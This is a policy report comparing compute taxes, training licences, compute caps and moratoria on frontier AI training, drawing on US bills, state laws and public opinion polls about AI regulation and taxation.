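# Public and developer acceptance of compute taxes compared with licensing or restrictions on frontier AI training

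## Taxes, licences, caps and bans on AI computing

Governments have four main instruments for slowing or overseeing the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They can tax the computing power used in training, require developers to obtain a licence before a large training run, legally cap the size of runs, or ban them. All four act on computing power ("compute") because it is the most tangible ingredient of AI. The chips are expensive, and the buildings that house them use electricity that is already metered. At the end of 2026, the United States appears to have none of the four in force for AI training. Voters and developers would therefore be judging policies that almost none of them have lived under.

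### Training, use and compute

Developers train an AI model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of numerical settings, which computers adjust until the model's output improves. After training, every question typed into a chatbot requires a new calculation, called inference. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training and inference need the same kind of hardware, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). A charge or restriction on these chips therefore affects people who use existing models as well as developers who train new ones.

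Lawmakers usually count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in American law. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, and analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted, so a fixed number in a statute falls further below the frontier as runs grow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill on the safety of the largest models, also counts any later training that a developer adds to an existing model, so splitting one large run into several smaller ones does not lower the count.

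### What a developer would have to do

Developers pay a compute tax on the computing they use, but no training run becomes illegal, so a company with enough money may train whatever it likes. The government collects revenue and may learn how much computing took place, but not whether the model is safe.

A training licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before a run above a set size. Fees may be very low and the regulator may grant every application, but developers still have to disclose information, wait for a decision and risk refusal. A compute cap is a limit that developers cannot exceed, even by paying more or showing good conduct. It may apply to one run, one firm or the whole industry, and each firm's share of an industry-wide cap is a quota. A tax fixes the price of compute and lets developers choose how much to use, whereas a cap fixes the quantity but not the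 cost of complying.

A moratorium is a ban meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains both a permanent ban and a moratorium. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency is running and has rules for reviewing models.

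Legal thresholds determine which developers have duties, but they do not cap how much computing anyone can use. A developer that passes 10^26 operations in California takes on duties to publish and report, but may still train a model ten times as large.

Licences also vary in what they cover. The Sanders–Casar bill would license both the company and the release of its product. Firms building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and federal approval before releasing any advanced model to the public, according to Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, resembles a licence less closely. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as making release conditional on taking part in federal testing,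 and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for non-compliance at at least $1 million a day. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner is even further from a licence. It would give the government access to a model for testing, but no power to refuse its release or order changes. The law firm King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

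American companies already need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. Licensing records reported by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

Mandatory safety standards differ from licences in that a developer must follow certain rules but does not need approval before it trains or sells a model. Pollsters often ask about standards where a reader might expect a question about licences. The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, with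 penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois has added yearly outside audits, which begin in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). A person who tells a pollster that AI companies should have to pass safety tests may be endorsing something like the Illinois law, something like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or a full licence, and the wording of the question often does not make clear which.

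### Taxing the hardware, the training or the tokens

"Compute tax" covers at least two taxes. A hardware tax is charged on the chips an owner holds, whether or not they are in use. A computation tax is charged on use, by the operation or by the hour that a chip runs. It can apply to training, when the model does not yet earn anything, or to inference, when the finished model is used. A token tax is charged at the inference stage, on the units of text (words or parts of words) that the model processes for its users. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines token taxes as usage-based surcharges on inference at the point of sale.

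Labels for these taxes can be confusing in the economic literature. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whose Brookings working paper is the usual reference on the subject, reserve "compute tax" for a tax on hardware and classify "token or compute use taxes" as taxes on output. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, adopts their distinction between stocks and flows but argues that a token tax with an exemption for business customers is just a sales tax and should not be called a compute tax at all. Neither text has a settled name for a charge on training computation itself.

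Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing tokens over taxing hardware, drawing on a theorem Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It implies that governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs, because firms rearrange production to avoid an input tax and the economy then produces less from the same resources. Compute is an input to drug research, fraud detection and many other products and services, so a tax on it would affect them all. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version of their working paper for general readers, Korinek and Lockwood liken such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis. In the working paper, they reserve compute taxes mainly for a distant stage in which AI systems themselves own and accumulate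 most capital, and recommend that even then the taxes should "exempt AI development".

That advice would spare the very activity that a tax on frontier training is meant to reach. But the disagreement is less direct than it seems, because the theorem is about how to raise revenue at the least cost. Someone who believes that training dangerous models imposes risks on everyone else has a different reason to tax it, which economists also apply to pollution: the price should include the harm. Economic Forces replies that compute may also bring benefits that its owners are never paid for, in which case the right corrective tax could be a subsidy, though the author admits to distrusting such arguments in either direction. Neither side has a measured figure for the harm or the benefit.

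Taxes on computing and taxes on tokens are both hard to define in law. A GPU that trains a language model can also render a video game. According to Economic Forces, a narrow legal definition would lead firms to relabel their computing, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token. A licence or cap with a threshold of 10^26 operations has the same problem, but only for the few companies near the threshold.

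### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, argue that a special tax on AI slows AI by making it more expensive and also raises revenue, but that these two effects conflict. A tax heavy enough to cut AI use sharply shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably leaves AI growing much as before. They add that the base of a tax on training compute also shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so revenue falls even though AI has not slowed.

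The severity of the conflict depends on how strongly developers respond to price, which Gordon and Patel do not estimate. As a rough illustration, suppose a tax at rate *t* on the price of compute reduces the quantity that developers buy to (1 + *t*)^(−ε) of its former level, where ε measures their responsiveness. Revenue, as a share of their spending before the tax, is then *t*(1 + *t*)^(−ε). If developers are sensitive to price (ε = 2), a tax of about 41 per cent halves their computing and raises about a fifth of their former spending. If they are much less sensitive (ε = 0.5), halving their computing takes a tax of 300 per cent, which raises one and a half times their former spending. A tax could therefore in principle both slow training and raise a lot of money, but only if developers are very reluctant to give up compute and a legislature approves a rate as high as 300 per cent. Gordon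 and Patel are probably right that a tax at the modest rates legislatures normally consider would do little to slow AI.

Besides correcting harm and redistributing gains, Faivre and Cen list a steady source of funds for regulators as a purpose of AI taxes. This third use needs far less money, and a low charge on compute could pay for inspectors without changing anyone's training plans. They also note that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority, while most other bills can need a supermajority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A tax may therefore become law with less political agreement than a licence needs.

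Most of the taxes now under discussion have little to do with slowing frontier training. Irwin and colleagues want token taxes to shore up public revenue as automation erodes the taxes that workers pay. The compute tax that has drawn popular attention, backed by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang among others, would fund a basic income, according to the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*. Senator Ron Wyden's draft of November 2026 would put a federal excise tax on gross receipts from data-centre services and withdraw several tax breaks, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Its declared purpose is to help the communities and workers most affected by data-centre construction. Senator Sanders has a separate bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in their shares, to start a public wealth fund. The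 economist Simon Johnson has defended a compute tax as a way to slow the automation of jobs, rather than the training of dangerous models.

By contrast, the sponsors of most licensing and ban proposals talk about catastrophe and loss of control, and rarely mention revenue. When one survey finds support for "taxing AI" and another finds support for "pausing AI", the respondents may well have been thinking about different problems.

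### What is law at the end of 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is the most complete list of AI taxes. Its 34 entries range from charges on data-centre water to taxes on layoffs, but none is a tax on training computation itself. The closest are taxes on computer equipment, cloud computing, data-centre electricity and tokens, and tariffs or export fees on AI chips.

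Virginia has enacted a related tax, which since 1 July 2026 has charged data centres $0.011 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and expires after two years. According to the National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), if receipts pass $600 million in a fiscal year, the state refunds the excess to data centres in proportion to their consumption. Receipts would reach that ceiling at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, beyond which the industry as a whole pays no additional tax. This suggests that the tax was not designed to restrain computing, and the National Law Review interprets it as a way to balance the state budget. The tax also applies equally to electricity for training and electricity for answering users' questions.

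A federal law of 3 December 2026 takes a similar approach. The trade outlet Coin Insider reports in *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* (2026) that federal energy regulators must now revise transmission prices so that data centres, including those that train AI, cover the extra costs they impose on the power grid. This raises the cost of computing somewhat, but it is a charge for a service, because a company that pays it gets grid capacity in return.

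Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules from late November 2026, finds that proposals in Congress for compulsory audits, pre-release evaluation and emergency shutdown have not yet become law, and that the administration has largely preferred voluntary arrangements. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two authors is now revising it for the Congress that begins in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Another Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress has enacted AI safeguards. This would limit the future supply of compute, but developers could still train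 models in their existing data centres.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set AI safety standards, but none of them requires developers to get permission to train a model. California's standards are in force, New York's take effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start in January 2028. All three states use a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the European Union's is 10^25.

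### Support, tolerance and compliance

Acceptance here means willingness to support a policy or at least to tolerate it. A voter who tells a pollster that a pause on AI sounds right is expressing support, without having to give anything up. A customer who grumbles when a token tax raises the price of a subscription, but keeps paying, is showing tolerance. Records of compliance are weak evidence of approval, because a developer may file every report that California requires while its lobbyists work to repeal the law, and a developer that sincerely favours licensing may still miss a deadline.

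The views of voters, AI users and developers all matter. Voters can elect legislators who will pass a law or remove those who did. Users would see a token tax on their bills or find that some uses had become too expensive, whereas a training licence would affect them only by delaying a product or preventing its release. Every instrument would affect developers directly, but a company, its chief executive and its staff may hold different views, so each needs separate evidence. For example, individual employees at leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer, told the Associated Press that he was not speaking for his employer, in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

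Pollsters have often asked about safety rules and pauses, and increasingly about taxes on AI companies, but no known study has surveyed the same respondents on both a tax on training compute and a training licence. Any ranking of the two must therefore rely on separate polls about each kind of policy and on experiments from other fields in which people chose between a price and a ban.

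## Public support for safety rules, licences, pauses and bans

American voters prefer binding safety rules for advanced AI to a ban on building more powerful systems, and they prefer such a ban to no regulation. The size of each majority depends heavily on which alternative pollsters offer. None of the questions below mentions a training licence or a limit on compute, so support for either can only be inferred from questions about reviews, tests and pauses.

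### Safety standards, a temporary ban or no regulation

The most direct comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June 2026 the institute, an American think tank, described three policies to 1,007 likely voters and asked them to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", the makers of AI models would face no new duties and users would carry all responsibility for illegal acts. "Regulatory guardrails" would legally require companies to put safety measures and security standards into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control. The "ban", which this report calls a moratorium, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved the new ones safe.

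Voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and over the ban by 66 to 21. They chose the ban over no regulation by 63 to 17. The rest were unsure.

Support for the same ban was therefore 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when it was standards. The two figures are consistent if many voters prefer standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 42 per cent chose the ban only in the first. The institute interprets the 63 per cent more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. It found a similar but smaller shift when it asked about banning local data centres.

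Which figure better indicates support for a real moratorium depends on the alternative. Congress has passed no binding safety rules for frontier models, so a voter comparing a proposed moratorium with existing federal law faces a question similar to the one on which the ban won. If a serious standards bill were also on offer, the 21 per cent figure would be more relevant. Opponents of a moratorium therefore have a reason to propose standards, even if they would prefer no law.

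The order of preference was the same in both parties. Democrats chose the ban over no regulation by 73 per cent to 11, and Republicans by 56 to 24. When the alternative was mandatory standards, support for the ban fell to 26 per cent among Democrats and 18 per cent among Republicans.

The wording probably favours standards. The full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains no argument against standards in any of these three choices, although, according to the institute's report, its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached. The institute also described standards as ensuring that models cannot help make bioweapons or escape control. Respondents who chose the ban knew they were giving up more powerful AI, at least for a while, but the institute mentioned nothing that respondents would lose under standards. Mentioning slower products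 or higher subscription prices might have narrowed the margin.

In the same survey, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8 per cent disagreed. Support was far higher than the 21 per cent for the ban, although both are conditional prohibitions on building. Part of the gap may come from the format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when it is presented without alternatives. "Smarter than humans" may also sound more distant and more alarming than "more powerful than those currently in existence", which could describe a model released next month.

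### How the alternative changes support for oversight

The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It used forced choices for five of the questions and asked respondents to support or oppose a single proposal in each of the other three.

| Oversight option | Alternative | Result | Case against oversight stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% | No |
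| Safety testing before release, required by law | Oppose | 71% to 13% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% | Yes |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | Yes |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% | No |
| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% to 19% | Yes |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% | Yes |
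| Government testing for national-security risks | Oppose | 59% to 23% | Yes |

Support seems to depend at least as much on the alternative offered as on whether voters were given a counterargument. When the institute stated the case against oversight, support ranged from 59 to 71 per cent, but required review drew only 65 per cent without any counterargument. Standards drew 78 per cent when the alternative was no rules at all, while oversight drew 65 per cent against voluntary review and 62 per cent against standards that companies set for themselves. Few voters want nothing done, but about a quarter are content to leave safety to the companies.

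The burden a measure places on companies explains little of the difference in support. The least popular measure was one of the mildest, an existing arrangement in which government experts test models with the cooperation of major AI companies. Democrats supported it less than Republicans did, 56 per cent to 65, which reverses their usual positions on government oversight. Some Democrats may have been reacting to the administration that would run the tests, since 94 per cent of Democrats in the sample disapproved of President Trump.

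The exact percentages warrant some caution because the institute recruited respondents through online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The 4.2-point margin of error covers chance variation, but not any differences between volunteers and other voters that the weights miss. The institute says that the pollster YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. The institute is also close to the campaign for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), which released an earlier poll, included a statement from an official of the AI Policy Network that "we need AI legislation now".

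The clearest reason to doubt the AI Policy Institute's detailed figures is their age pattern, which differs from that in other polls. The institute found that concern about AI rose from 41 per cent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, in which voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace. The three pollsters asked different questions, so their results may not conflict, but the AI Policy Institute's age figures need more support than its totals.

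Surveys with better samples also find majority support for a more cautious approach to AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement meant to stay ahead of countries such as China. Neither result shows what form of regulation respondents would prefer.

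### Support for tests and approval before release

The institute's closest question to licensing included a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market". Voters preferred it to light-touch oversight by 68 per cent to 20, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans in favour. Officials can refuse a licence, and many respondents presumably knew that drug regulators can reject a drug. But the option described only "a formal review process" before wide release, with no mention of what would happen if a model failed.

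The question on requiring companies to submit their models for government review before release has the same uncertainty. It could describe a full licence, if reviewers could refuse, or access without a veto, as Senator Warner has proposed. One poll that did specify a power to refuse, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, found that 80 per cent of adults supported federal authority to block a risky AI system.

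*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation that tested something closer to a licence. The main proposal would require certain AI programs to pass a government test for illegal conduct, biased decisions and security weaknesses before anyone could use them. In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults received a briefing on each proposal, then arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed, before answering.

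Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found the arguments against these rules convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. At the end, 79 per cent supported the test, compared with 81 per cent in the previous year's survey. Support was 84 per cent among Republicans and 81 per cent among Democrats. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents also wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use and order companies to fix problems, and 74 per cent wanted companies to disclose training data to the government on request.

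This is stronger evidence than answers to a bare question, because many respondents accepted that regulation has drawbacks and supported it anyway. But it concerns a different kind of AI, programs that make decisions about people's health care, loans, jobs, welfare or criminal cases, where it is easy to imagine who an error might harm. A frontier training run has no identifiable victim, and the danger lies in what a later model might do. The Maryland sample also came from opt-in panels, like the AI Policy Institute's.

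All these tests and reviews would take place once a model exists. A training licence would come earlier, when the developer has a plan, a budget and a data centre but no model to examine, so officials would have to judge the developer's precautions and its forecast of what the model could do. It is unclear whether voters who support testing a finished product would also accept a regulator who stops a company from making it. The drug comparison suggests that they might, since drug companies need permission to begin human trials as well as to sell, but the institute mentioned only the review before sale in its question.

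In an AI Policy Institute survey, 86 per cent of respondents said the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute's report lists several ways to control AI, including licensing specialised chips, cutting off access to a model and shutting down the power to a data centre. Respondents heard about none of these methods, so the result does not show support for any particular one. The survey's only question about restricting hardware was about export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, which 64 per cent supported and 16 per cent opposed. Support for restricting an adversary's computing is a poor guide to opinion about restrictions on American companies. Republicans were the most likely to support export controls, at 72 per cent, but the least likely of any party group to support joining other countries in shared safety standards,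 at 49 per cent.

### Whom people trust to decide

Americans agree much less about who should issue licences than about the need for oversight. In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). On a ten-point scale of importance, 78 per cent rated monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, with choices including the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, and a partnership of several countries.

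The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who did choose an institution, more than half preferred one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that a respondent trusts none of these institutions with advanced AI. Such a respondent might prefer a ban or a strict cap to a licence that relies on an official's judgement. The survey asked no follow-up question to separate the two groups.

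People who valued monitoring more were more likely to choose institutions outside private industry. In the researchers' regression, each additional point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" by about 23 per cent and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12 per cent. It lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9 per cent. Worry about Chinese leadership in AI, by contrast, raised the odds of choosing either the US government or American companies. RAND's question was about who should run the systems, so someone who wanted companies to operate AI and a public agency to license them could express only the first preference.

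Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The three public authorities together had 61 per cent, almost the same as the 62 per cent who chose government-led over company-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A majority therefore wants public control but is divided over which authority should exercise it. A federal licensing office could face opposition from people who want licensing but would rather leave it to their state, or who distrust the president in office.

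The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked adults who should decide how it is developed. They ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies that develop AI, which came fourth. A licensing law could draw on this support for scientists by having independent ones assess applications, although a government would still need to enforce the decisions.

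### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Most polls on AI rules cover only Americans and ask about one policy at a time. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a policy at random to measure how much each one affects people's choices.

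Each respondent read a short account of benefits and risks, then saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

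Safety mattered most. Proposals to improve safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals to strengthen innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large.

The 12 points are an average over all pairs, including the roughly 43 per cent in which both proposals had the same purpose. If those pairs are excluded, the gap implies that safety beat innovation by about 61 per cent to 39 when the two competed directly. By the same calculation, government beat firms by only about 53 to 47. Both margins are much narrower than the AI Policy Institute found with its question on safety review and AI opportunity, partly because respondents were also weighing two other features. Another reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg kept inattentive respondents in their main analysis, and careless answers move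 results towards an even split, though they report that their findings hold among attentive respondents alone.

Countries differed more on who should regulate AI than on the reason for regulating it. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, even though Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, those in Brazil slightly preferred rules written by firms, and those in India and South Africa showed no significant preference. A licensing scheme that Germans trust could therefore face more doubt in Brazil, where people may have less confidence in the state's ability to run it.

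In the same experiment, respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Americans are probably divided by party. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. An internationally agreed cap on training would therefore have the least public support in the two countries with the largest AI industries.

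Lundgren and Tallberg varied the purpose, author and geographical reach of their proposals but left the legal instrument unspecified, so they did not test taxes, licences, caps or bans. Their findings fit a licence more obviously than a tax, since licensing means government control for the sake of safety. But a government could also justify a tax on dangerous training as a safety measure, and the experiment does not show whether respondents would have liked that less than a licence. The three areas of use they studied are also very different from training general-purpose models.

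### Pausing AI or slowing it down

Most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023, well before the alarms of 2026. In a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute that year, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The two questions differ too much to show a trend. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast in 2026, a wider gap than on the safety rules that the AI Policy Institute tested.

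Support for a temporary or permanent halt to advanced AI development varies far more. In a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68 per cent of likely voters supported the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63 per cent of Republicans supported the bill. A Politico poll that month found 48 per cent in favour of pausing more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A later Quinnipiac University poll gave respondents four options, ranging from a pause to an acceleration, and 30 per cent chose a pause, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report.

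| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Support or oppose a pause combined with a superintelligence ban | 68% to 25% |
| Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in support |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Politico, reported by Common Dreams | Pause or continue development | 48% to 31% |
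| Quinnipiac, reported by El Balad | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |

Although the polls in the table used different samples and wordings, roughly two-thirds of respondents support a pause when the alternative is to oppose it or leave AI unregulated, and less than a third do when they can choose a milder form of control. Politico's poll is the main exception, as only about half chose a pause even though the alternative was to continue. A fifth of its respondents chose neither option, compared with 7 per cent in the Data for Progress poll, so much of the shortfall may reflect indecision rather than opposition.

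The Data for Progress result is also hard to interpret because the bill combines a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence, licensing requirements and, according to the Associated Press, prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The poll found two-thirds support for the whole package, but support for each part alone could be different. The poll also appeared a day after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who think AI is risky care more about safety rules, so such news may raise support for a pause, and support may fall again when there is less of it.

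Quinnipiac's question best shows where most Americans stand, because it let them choose something between stopping development and continuing as before. 77 per cent wanted development to pause or slow down while someone assesses the safety of powerful systems, and about three wanted only a slowdown for every two who wanted a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a national poll from September, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

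Competition with China does not appear to change many people's minds about AI safety when polls ask about it in general terms. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China in AI, but 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as highly important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. These priorities might be harder to maintain during a real pause, especially if a Chinese company released a better model while American laboratories waited.

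The 47 per cent who told Quinnipiac they wanted to slow AI down were endorsing a result that governments could pursue in several ways. A licensing backlog, a cap that rises a little each year or a steep compute tax would each delay new models. Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so most people accept delay as a side effect of safety rules. The finding does not show whether they would accept delay as the purpose of a tax.

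## Public support for taxing AI

Most Americans support taxing AI companies when pollsters tie the revenue to a popular use, such as retraining workers. Pollsters have seldom asked about the tax alone, and none of the questions discussed below is about a tax on training compute. In one survey that offered both a tax on AI companies and a ban on AI, more than twice as many respondents chose the tax as the ban.

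### What pollsters propose to tax

Pollsters tend to ask about taxing companies and leave the details of the tax vague. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) covers a tax on "AI companies and data centers", while Data for Progress asked about a tax on AI companies. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* includes a question on taxing the companies that profit most from AI, and Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* discusses a tax on AI profits. A poll for Working Families Power, an organising and research group that partners with the Working Families Party, asked about taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, according to The New Republic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) covers a proposal to take half of AI companies' stock.

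| Who or what would pay | Poll | Use of the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and data centres | Verasight, early June | Dividend to all Americans | 39.9% chose it (several answers allowed) |
| AI companies | Data for Progress | Job training, job creation, unemployment insurance or basic income | 74%, 74%, 70% and 59% in support |
| Companies that profit most from AI | Blue Rose Research | Protecting workers from job loss | 49%, against 27% for a wealth tax |
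| AI profits | Just Capital | Cash payments | First choice in almost every group |
| Corporations that replace workers with AI | Working Families Power, in The New Republic | Retraining and education | 80% or more for the programmes; no separate figure for the tax |
| Half of AI companies' stock | Verasight, late June | Publicly owned fund | 69% in support |

This list does not include chips, tokens or training computation. Data centres come closest to compute, but Verasight put them in the same option as AI companies, and more than half of its respondents were worried about the health effects of AI data centres. People who chose that option may have been thinking about noise from a nearby data centre, or about rich companies, rather than about computing.

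Respondents would also not pay any of these taxes directly, but companies could pass part of the cost to customers through higher prices or to staff through lower wages. Neither the Verasight question on AI companies and data centres nor the Blue Rose question mentions this. Users would notice a token tax more readily, so support for taxing AI use is probably no higher than support for taxing AI companies.

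### Taxes, bans and the power to block a model

On 3–8 June 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. The largest share, 39.9 per cent, chose taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the revenue to all Americans as a dividend. Free retraining followed with 37.3 per cent, easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3, removing tax breaks for data centres with 35.9, and linking student loan repayments to employment and income with 24.5. A ban on the use of AI was chosen by 17.7 per cent, and 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

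This is the closest any of these polls comes to directly comparing a tax with a ban, because the same people saw both in one list. But the tax option included a dividend for everyone, and someone who wanted the dividend might not care much how the government raised the money. The ban was also far broader than a ban on frontier training. Its full wording was "Ban the use of AI. Strictly enforce these regulations." Taken literally, that would cover a student's chatbot and a hospital's scan-reading software, but it might let companies keep training models that nobody could use. Someone who wants to stop the largest training runs could easily reject it.

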